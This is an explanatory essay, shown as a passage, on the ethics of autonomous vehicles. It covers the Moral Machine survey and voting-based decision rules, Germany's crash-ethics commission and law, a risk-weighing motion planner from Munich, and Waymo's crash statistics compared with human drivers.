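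This random mixing let the researchers isolate the effect of each attribute. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how much one attribute, such as being young, changes a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, it is the share of young-versus-old dilemmas in which users spared the younger group, minus the share in which they spared the older group. Other attributes, such as who was crossing legally, differ at random between the two groups, so over millions of decisions they balance out.

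The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age was 0.49. One group always survived and the other always died, so users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

Because the AMCE is an average, different patterns of decisions can produce the same value. If users spare the young 90% of the time when the young are crossing legally and 60% of the time when they are not, the effect of age is 0.8 in the first situation and 0.2 in the second. If the two situations are equally common, the AMCE is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if half the users always spared the young and the other half ignored age. The AMCE therefore measures how far an attribute moved the decisions, but not how many people wanted that attribute to count.

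### What people chose

Users' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, with age the weakest of the three. The next strongest was for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally, followed by people of higher status, the fit, and women. Users only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving.

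Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's. Users most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The character labelled a criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

About 490,000 users also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits split users into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly, and both older and younger respondents favoured the young.

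Countries differed more. For the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues put the nine AMCEs on a common scale and had an algorithm group the countries whose scores lay closest together. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere, as was its preference for people of high status.
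- The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence. It favoured the young, the fit, women and people of high status more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

The preferences also correlated with national characteristics. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its answers differed from American ones, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The other plotted correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, which shows a pattern with many exceptions. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number of people, while those in collectivist cultures, which stress respect for elders, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Respondents from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. The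 preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women had better health and survival prospects relative to men.

In countries with more economic inequality, users also showed a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may shape both inequality and those preferences, but they do not claim to have found the cause. This is awkward for a manufacturer that wants to respect local values, because a car that followed them would tend to give homeless pedestrians the worst odds in the most unequal countries.

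### From answers to a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), including three of the Moral Machine's researchers, proposed a four-step method for using the answers to automate decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* argues that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without settling on any, so a machine could use society's aggregated opinion instead. They meant this as a last resort, for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the crash and the law does not determine what to do.

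1. Collect comparisons. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, or about 14 each.
2. Learn a model of each voter. The model gives a weight to each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls, the total number of characters, and whether they are passengers. Multiplying features by weights and adding up gives the outcome a score. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(score of x − score of z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 84%. A computer finds the weights that make the voter's real answers most likely.
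3. Average the weights of all the voters into one summary model. A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once they have the summary model, the choice among common voting rules hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the highest-scoring outcome.

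As with the braking ratio, the averaging in step 3 lets a strongly held view outweigh a majority. "Strongly held" here means that the person answered consistently, because consistent answers produce large weights. Suppose that only lives and children count, and that the car can save either one child or two adults. Two voters give each life a weight of 1 and add nothing for a child, so they score the child at 1 and the adults at 2. A third voter also gives each life a weight of 1 but adds 4.5 for a child, and so scores the child at 5.5. Two of the three would save the adults. But the averaged weights are 1 per life and 1.5 extra per child, so the child scores 2.5, the adults score 2, and the car saves the child.

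Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with elections held among the individual models, and the winners matched in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the summary model reproduces the individual models' votes, not how well those models match the voters. In simulations with artificial voters, models built from 30 answers each led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, but real users had given only about 14 answers each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect many of the errors to cancel out across a large population, and they point to later work that improved the individual models by pooling information among voters.

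Other researchers built on this approach in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), with kidney exchanges and court decisions in mind as well as cars with failing brakes.

### Majorities, minorities and lotteries

Suppose that 60% of voters would spare the younger of two people and 40% would spare the older. Under majority rule, the car always spares the younger person, so 1,000 older people die in 1,000 such crashes and the minority's votes have no effect. Under a lottery weighted by the votes, the car spares the younger person 60% of the time, so about 600 older and 400 younger people die. If the 40% instead wanted the car to ignore age, a coin toss could decide their share of the lottery, and the younger person would survive 80% of the time.

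Averaging people's weights might look like a compromise between these two methods. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show that it gives minorities less than their share. They model a population with two groups, each of one mind, and give every person's view the same strength, which rules out the reversal in the last example. Then they ask how often the minority gets its way in the dilemmas on which the groups disagree. Their geometry gives these results when everyone answers honestly:

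| Minority's share of voters | Groups disagree on a third of dilemmas | On half | On five sixths | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | wins 39% of disputes | 37% | 26% | 40% |
| 20% | wins 18% of disputes | 16% | 6% | 20% |

The minority loses most ground when the groups are furthest apart, which is when it has most reason to want protection.

People who know how the averaging works can also misstate their views to pull the result towards them. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly to its own true preference. If the two groups eventually stop changing their reports, the majority therefore wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, they never reach that point. With a 40% minority, this happens once the groups disagree on more than about 77% of dilemmas.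 Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean produces a stable result, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest.

Real populations do not split into two uniform blocs, and Feffer and colleagues say they chose this model for clarity. The Moral Machine results are also somewhat reassuring, because no demographic group that Awad and colleagues measured had preferences opposite to the rest. But Moral Machine users had little reason to misstate their views, since no car would act on them, whereas a binding vote would give people a reason to do so.

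The lottery does better on both counts. It gives a minority its proportional share, and nobody gains by lying, because any person's answer might be the one drawn. Economists have still found it unattractive because it leaves a grave decision to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The timing of the draw also matters. A new draw for each crash spreads the risk between young and old. A single draw for a whole fleet would put one person's morality into every car, although the chance before the draw of sparing the younger person would still be 60%.

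### Who answered, and what they could say

The people who used the Moral Machine chose to visit it. Among those who gave their details, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Older people, who would lose most from a rule that favours the young, had little weight in the totals.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several replies. They reweighted the US answers to match the census on sex, age, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians. The country clusters also fit earlier research on culture, which would be surprising if the answers were noise. And the sample resembles the people likely to adopt driverless cars first. The first two replies are fairly good evidence that the broad pattern is real, though reweighting can't correct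 for other differences between people who enjoy moral puzzles online and everyone else. The third is useful to a company that wants to know its customers, but the cars could also hit people who aren't early adopters.

A more damaging criticism is that the questions gave users no way to say that age or sex should be irrelevant. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simpler versions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom to kill, and its answers resembled the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% preferring to save women over men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that took them into account.

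In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noted that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, so choosing equality didn't sound like killing anyone. Bigman and Gray had tested a version whose third option did mention killing, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But on jaywalking, 53.1% now preferred to spare the people who obeyed the law.

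The reply also included unpublished data. After their dilemmas, 585,531 users had used sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex and fitness. For social status, users favoured equal treatment on the sliders, although they had not in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that users would not want a car to act on. For age, users still favoured the young. The sliders started from an estimate based on each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final settings, but the pattern was similar among users who moved them.

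Both methods therefore suggest that most people do not want cars to weigh sex, fitness or status. On age, the answer depends on how researchers ask. The AMCE of 0.49 can't settle it, because the figure would be the same if 49% of users always spared the young and 51% ignored age altogether. (Germany's ethics commission had already rejected any weighing of personal features in 2017.)

### Certain deaths

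In the Moral Machine, it is certain that the figure ahead is a child and that the child will die. Real driving software can't be certain of either. LaCroix notes that a self-driving test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked with a bicycle, after apparently switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object.

Awad and colleagues concede that their assumption was technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the study manageable. They also argue that society should agree on rules for dilemmas in advance, even if those dilemmas turn out to be rare. That seems right, but adding uncertainty changes what a designer needs to learn from the public.

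If staying on course carries a 30% risk of killing a child and swerving carries a 60% risk of killing an adult, the car should swerve only if its cost function counts a child's death as more than twice as bad as an adult's, because the adult's death is twice as likely. Someone who would spare the child when both deaths are certain has shown only that they count the child's death as worse, not how much worse. An engineer cannot infer the ratio from the size of the majority either. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a similar project on kidney patients, where people preferring the young patient 90% of the time does not mean that society values that patient nine times as much.

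Researchers could ask people about risks instead of deaths that are certain. Those questions would be harder to answer, and the Moral Machine drew millions of people partly because its questions were so easy.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfect survey would only show what people think. LaCroix objects that machine-learning researchers have started to treat survey answers as a substitute for moral facts. These researchers usually judge a system with a benchmark, which is a set of examples plus a measure of how well the system does on them. If the examples come from the Moral Machine, a high score means the software agrees with the average respondent, who may be wrong. Dilemmas also make poor benchmarks because philosophers tend to use ones that have no agreed answer.

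Bigman and Gray illustrate the same gap with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between killing Black and white pedestrians, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that self-driving cars should copy it.

Defenders of voting can reasonably reply that they never said the majority was right. Noothigattu and colleagues start from the absence of agreed principles and offer aggregated opinion as an approximation that society might accept. This is a proceduralist argument, like Gabriel's. It works even if there is no moral truth for the vote to discover, but it requires a fair procedure, and the Moral Machine was not designed as one. Its users were playing what Awad and colleagues call a "serious game", without a prior debate or a roll of eligible voters. The researchers also chose the attributes that users judged. They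 included fitness and social status, left out race, religion and disability, and gave users no way to remove an attribute. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the choice of features may be contentious.

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Awad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, claim less for the data than that title might suggest. They write that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what society prefers, and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. They want officials to know what the public thinks so that a government that refuses to give children priority can explain why and prepare for the anger when a car kills a child. In the supplement, they add that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others or suggest that cars should discriminate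 in any of the ways the site presents.

Members of the team later wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that crowdsourced ethics should play a "modest yet valuable" role. According to VentureBeat, Bonnefon stressed that the website was no substitute for a real way of making public decisions. Regulators would still have to decide who has a say, and what to do when neither the experts nor the public can agree.

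A voting system has had better-suited voters in at least one other setting. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a version that helps 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. They knew the work, and many compared up to 100 pairs of options, enough for the models to predict their choices about 90% of the time. A food charity can list and ask everyone its decisions affect, which would be much harder for a car because those people include anyone who might cross the road in front of it.

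## Germany's crash rules and a motion planner that weighs risk

Germany's crash rules came from a commission of experts, not a public vote. The transport ministry appointed the commission to write ethical rules for automated driving, and parliament later put some of those rules into law.

### The commission and its 20 rules

The commission first met in September 2016 and finished in June 2017. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, published by the ministry (BMVI in German) in 2017, lists 14 members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The others included philosophers, law professors, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor, the head of the consumer federation, the president of the motoring club ADAC, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. None came from a pedestrians' or cyclists'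 organisation.

Most of the 20 rules have little to do with choosing victims. Under them, the state should license automated driving systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Cars should drive defensively, it should always be clear whether the person or the machine is in charge, and accountability should move from motorists to manufacturers, operators and public authorities. The commission thought society might have a duty to introduce the technology if it saves lives, but was wary of forcing anyone to use it.

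Rules 7 to 9 cover unavoidable crashes. Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. The commission saw that this could backfire, for instance if the damaged property was a road tanker that then spilled its oil, but preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement. Under Rule 8, nobody can program a real choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court can look back at the circumstances and find the driver not culpable, whereas a programmer has to decide before the circumstances arise.

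Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and bars people who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who don't. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the same rule.

### What it left open about numbers

Rule 9 therefore seems to forbid counting lives and then to permit it. The ban comes from constitutional law. In a 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The rule permits counting because engineers program a car before anyone knows whom it will endanger. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody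 knows who will be harmed.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a car must hit either a group of five people or one person standing alone, and each of the six is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. If the car always hits the smaller group, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 6. If it always stays on course, and the group is in its path half the time, each person's chance is 1 in 2. All six should therefore prefer a car that hits the smaller group. But if one of them always cycles alone, that person dies every time under this rule and only half the time if the car stays on course. The commission made its argument conditional on the programming reducing every road user's risk "in equal measure", and the cyclist's case shows how easily that condition can fail.

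The commission did not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It did think that when several people are already in immediate danger, it seems reasonable to demand the course that leads to the fewest deaths, but it reached no consensus on this and recommended further study. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds the reasoning confused, and it does read like a text by people who disagreed. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, had argued elsewhere that saving many people can't justify killing one, but that there is still a duty to minimize deaths.

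### What parliament put into the law

In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* by the law firm Bird & Bird. In July 2021, the Autonomous Driving Act added a clause on crashes to the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz.

The clause requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one protected interest or another, human life has the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may not, in Kirchmair's translation, provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

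Parliament left out the rest of Rule 9. Kirchmair points out that the Act contains no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the larger number. However, under a 2022 decree, a car may not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a statement by a Mercedes official.

Under Germany's rules, a driverless car must not favour a child over a pensioner or its passenger over a pedestrian. The manufacturer decides whether the car should swerve away from five people towards one, subject to a general instruction to reduce harm. Kirchmair's main complaint is that software needs a more exact instruction, and that for a law to govern code, "we have to put numbers in the law".

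### How a regulator could check

The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves driverless cars under the 2022 decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. The manufacturer must declare that the car complies and submit a functional description, a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The authority can re-examine the car at any time and demand access to its software and algorithms. It must revoke the permit if the cars stop complying with the crash clause, or if the manufacturer withheld data that mattered to the approval.

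The authority could use these powers to run the software twice through the same simulated emergency, changing only the pedestrian from an adult to a child. A different path would not prove a breach, because the decree also requires the car to predict how the people around it will move, and a child may well move less predictably than an adult. The authority would have to look inside the software to see whether age changed the predicted movement, which seems lawful, or the penalty for hitting the person, which is not. That is feasible if the software has a separate cost function that sets the penalty, but a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may have no such penalty to inspect.

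Checking after a crash is harder. The Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store its position, speed, acceleration and software version, among other things, for crashes and near misses. The list does not expressly include how the car classified the people around it or how it scored the paths it rejected, so an investigator might not be able to tell from the required data whether it had weighed anyone's age.

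### Experts, majorities and rights

The commission's ban conflicts with the answers from the Moral Machine, whose users preferred to spare the young, the fit and people of high status. Defenders of the ban can reply that rights exist to protect people such as a homeless pedestrian, who would lose a vote about whom to spare. German lawyers find that protection in the first article of the constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable, and most read it as a strict ban on sacrificing some people to save others.

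The objection is that a minister picked 14 people, two of them from carmakers, and their reading of dignity came to apply to everyone. Kirchmair notes that the German position draws heavily on Kant and that lawyers in neighbouring Austria dispute it. He argues that the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life, at least does not prohibit a car from saving the larger number of people. He also thinks the programming should be acceptable to most people, and surveys show that most want the car to save more lives.

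I think the charge that the law imposes the experts' views on the public is weaker than it looks, because the two groups disagree least where the law is strictest. Most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys also wanted equal treatment regardless of sex, fitness and status, though the evidence on age is mixed. The experts and the public do disagree about whether to save the greater number. Kirchmair notes that people still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. But parliament did not enact the experts' ban on offsetting lives, so the law doesn't force that view on anyone.

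Kirchmair also gives a reason not to treat the surveys as unconditional support for deciding by the number of lives saved. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson observed that most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five. The "problem" in trolley problem was originally how to explain this difference. Survey answers about diverting the trolley alone show a preference for saving five over one, but not the conditions people attach to it.

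### A planner that weighs risk

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich, working with an ethics researcher, have tried to write such judgements into driving software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes their motion planner, the part of an automated driving system that chooses the car's path. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to each road user. It discards unacceptable paths if it has better ones, then takes the path with the lowest penalty score.

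Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that is, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of a serious injury. To estimate it, the planner first works out how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

Δv = closing speed × (other party's mass) / (combined mass)

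If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 50 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3 km/h. The planner then converts this into harm with the formula

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where the constants come from American crash records and c_area depends on where the impact falls. Cyclists and pedestrians have their own version, because they have no car body around them. The formula leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics on purpose, in line with the commission's rule.

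Five principles then guide the choice of path:

- **Total risk.** The planner adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people. Lower is better.
- **Equality.** It adds a cost for differences between people's risks.
- **The worst-off.** It adds a cost for the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable.
- **Responsibility.** It counts part of a person's risk for less if that person caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of their mass.
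- **Maximum acceptable risk.** It rejects any path above a set limit unless no better path exists. A car might therefore stay behind a group of cyclists instead of overtaking.

The responsibility principle is the most contentious of these. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount reach 100%, because at 100% the car would ignore the person altogether. They also concede that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

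The researchers compared their ethical planner, which gave its principles equal weight, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some built to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at clearly lower risk than the selfish one did. The added risk to the car was smaller than the reduction in risk to other road users.

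The simulated accidents give weaker support. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the tests could not cover responsibility. Overall, the simulations are decent evidence that the planner shifts estimated risk as intended, but they show little about injuries.

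Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the risk limit unset, and said that all road users should agree on them. A later paper, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), makes a first attempt to put a number on the limit by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport. Another, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), modifies the planner and tries to improve its predictions.

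### The cyclist and the passenger

A hypothetical case shows how much those weights matter. A car with one passenger is passing a cyclist on a narrow road and can take one of two paths. Any collision would do the same serious harm to whoever is hurt. The example counts that harm as 1, so that risk equals probability, and leaves out speed and comfort.

| | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
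|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Path B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |

A planner that minimises total risk would choose path A, while one that protects the worst-off person would choose path B. Over 1,000 such encounters, path A would injure about 20 cyclists and no passengers, and path B would injure about 15 of each.

The Munich planner would take path B because of its equality principle. Its worst-off principle scores the two paths the same, since it depends on harm and not on probability, and the harms are equal. Path A scores 1 for average risk and 2 for the gap between the two people, while path B scores 1.5 and 0. With equal weights, the totals are 3 for A and 1.5 for B, and the planner picks the lower one. It would switch to A only if someone set the weight on average risk to more than four times the weight on equality. A maximum acceptable risk of 1.8% would rule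 out A whatever the weights.

A selfish planner would also take path A, because it leaves the passenger at no risk. A regulator who saw only that choice could not tell whether the car was minimising total risk, which the Mercedes rule seems to allow, or only its passenger's risk, which the rule forbids. To find out, the regulator would need to add a third path, say with a 1% risk to the cyclist and 0.5% to the passenger. A car that minimises total risk would switch to it, while a selfish car would stay on A.

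### Do trolley cases matter?

Kirchmair reports that most moral philosophers do not find the trolley problem debate especially useful for self-driving cars. A trolley case has two options and certain deaths, whereas a real car repeatedly compares many paths, nearly all of which end with nobody hurt. The choices that matter most are routine ones, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Kirchmair adds that comparisons with shooting down a hijacked aircraft are also misleading, because a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm and does not target anyone. TUM (2023) likewise presented the Munich planner as a way to spread risk instead of making an either/or choice.

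Although nobody is certain to die on path A or path B, the designer must still decide who bears the risk, and so must choose between five cyclists and 15 passengers. Multiplying every risk in the table by 50 turns the case into something close to a trolley problem, in which path A certainly hits the cyclist and path B gives each person a 75% chance of being hit. The total-risk rule still favours A, and the worst-off rule still favours B. Small risks also add up. If leaving cyclists slightly less room raises their risk of death by one in ten million each time, and a country's cars overtake cyclists a billion times a year, 100 more cyclists die that year.

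Risk differs from the trolley case in one way: a person can reasonably accept a small risk in return for safer roads, whereas the lone person on the trolley track gets nothing in return. This is the commission's vaccination argument, and it works best for people who sometimes cycle and sometimes ride in these cars. Someone who never rides in one is in a position closer to that of the person on the track. The critics seem right that trolley cases are a poor guide to what engineers should build and test, but they have not shown that the moral question goes away.

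### Rules in other countries

Germany's two main prohibitions now have counterparts in EU law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) bars fully automated vehicles from weighting lives by personal characteristics and from ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation's definitions and the uses it covers. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended up to May 2026, allows approval under the EU regulation in place of a German permit.

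Under the 2022 text, a car's crash strategy should also take account of road users' vulnerability. This plainly covers a cyclist facing a lorry, but it is less clear whether it covers an 80-year-old pedestrian, who is more likely than a 20-year-old to die in the same collision. If frailty counts as vulnerability, the car should take more care to avoid the older person, which is the opposite of what Moral Machine users wanted, but if it counts as a personal characteristic, the car must ignore it, as the Munich planner does.

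The EU regulation has no explicit rule on weighing numbers of lives either. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had declined to offer a concrete solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public.

The rules from outside Germany that Kirchmair, and Geisslinger and colleagues, mention are more general than Germany's. Nevada allowed self-driving cars in 2011, ten years before Germany wrote its crash clause, and Australia, China and Japan were adapting their laws when Kirchmair wrote. Britain has chosen a general standard of driving. A United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules says automated vehicles shall not cause "any non-tolerable risk", and a manufacturer could defend either path A or path B under that wording.

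## Robotaxis and how safe is safe enough

Whether a risk is tolerable depends partly on what it replaces, and a robotaxi usually replaces a human driver. The fullest comparison of the two comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By the end of March 2026, they had driven 220.6 million miles this way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

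### Waymo's crash record

On its safety data page, Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 94%. Waymo counts a crash whoever caused it. The main types of injury crash show how uneven the improvement is:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
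|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |

Rear-end crashes showed the least improvement. Driverless cars run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), so in many of the 73 cases another driver probably hit the Waymo. The counts don't show whether the Waymo had braked in a way that driver didn't expect.

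The 94% figure comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Because chance can greatly affect such a small count, the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means a reduction of between about 83% and 99%. Even an 83% reduction would be a large improvement, but the interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the estimate of 50.

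Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Suppose human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Over 220.6 million miles they would average 2.2, but about 11% of the time they would have none by luck. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that chance down to 5%. In the meantime, Waymo points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was simulating its own product.

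The newest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crash rates is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles, about a quarter of Waymo's current total. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmarks, results that Britain's Department for Transport cites in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Waymo's latest figures, which use the same methods, are slightly better.

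### Who chose the human benchmark

Waymo's own employees wrote the papers that define the human benchmark, including an extension to freeways by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), though the published comparison leaves out freeways. The researchers start from police crash records and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since a mile in the centre of San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb.

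A correction for unreported crashes substantially increases Waymo's estimated safety advantage. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate from about 2.66 to 3.91 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.71, which is 82% below the corrected human rate and 73% below the uncorrected one. The correction is reasonable, because a robotaxi company must report crashes that ordinary drivers often don't, but it uses a national estimate that may not fit each city.

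Other choices probably work against Waymo. The benchmark ignores the time of day, and *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. If robotaxis do more late-night driving than the average car, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving the same hours. An empty robotaxi has no one inside to injure, which could lower Waymo's injury rate, but airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, fell by about as much as injuries.

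In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an outside check of Waymo's safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

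Even IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo volunteered. Other robotaxi companies don't volunteer theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report crashes, but this can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence only about Waymo's own robotaxis.

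Streetsblog USA's headline raises a different objection, that human drivers are too low a bar. The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and careless drivers, who drive a tenth of the miles, have ten. The average is then 1.9. A robotaxi with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would beat that average by 21% but still crash 50% more often than a careful driver.

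Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. But it cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its robotaxis with newer human-driven cars and found 90% fewer injury claims. In the invented example, a reduction of 82% from the average would give Waymo about 0.34 crashes per million miles, well below the careful driver's rate. The low benchmark would matter more for a company that beat it only slightly.

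### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

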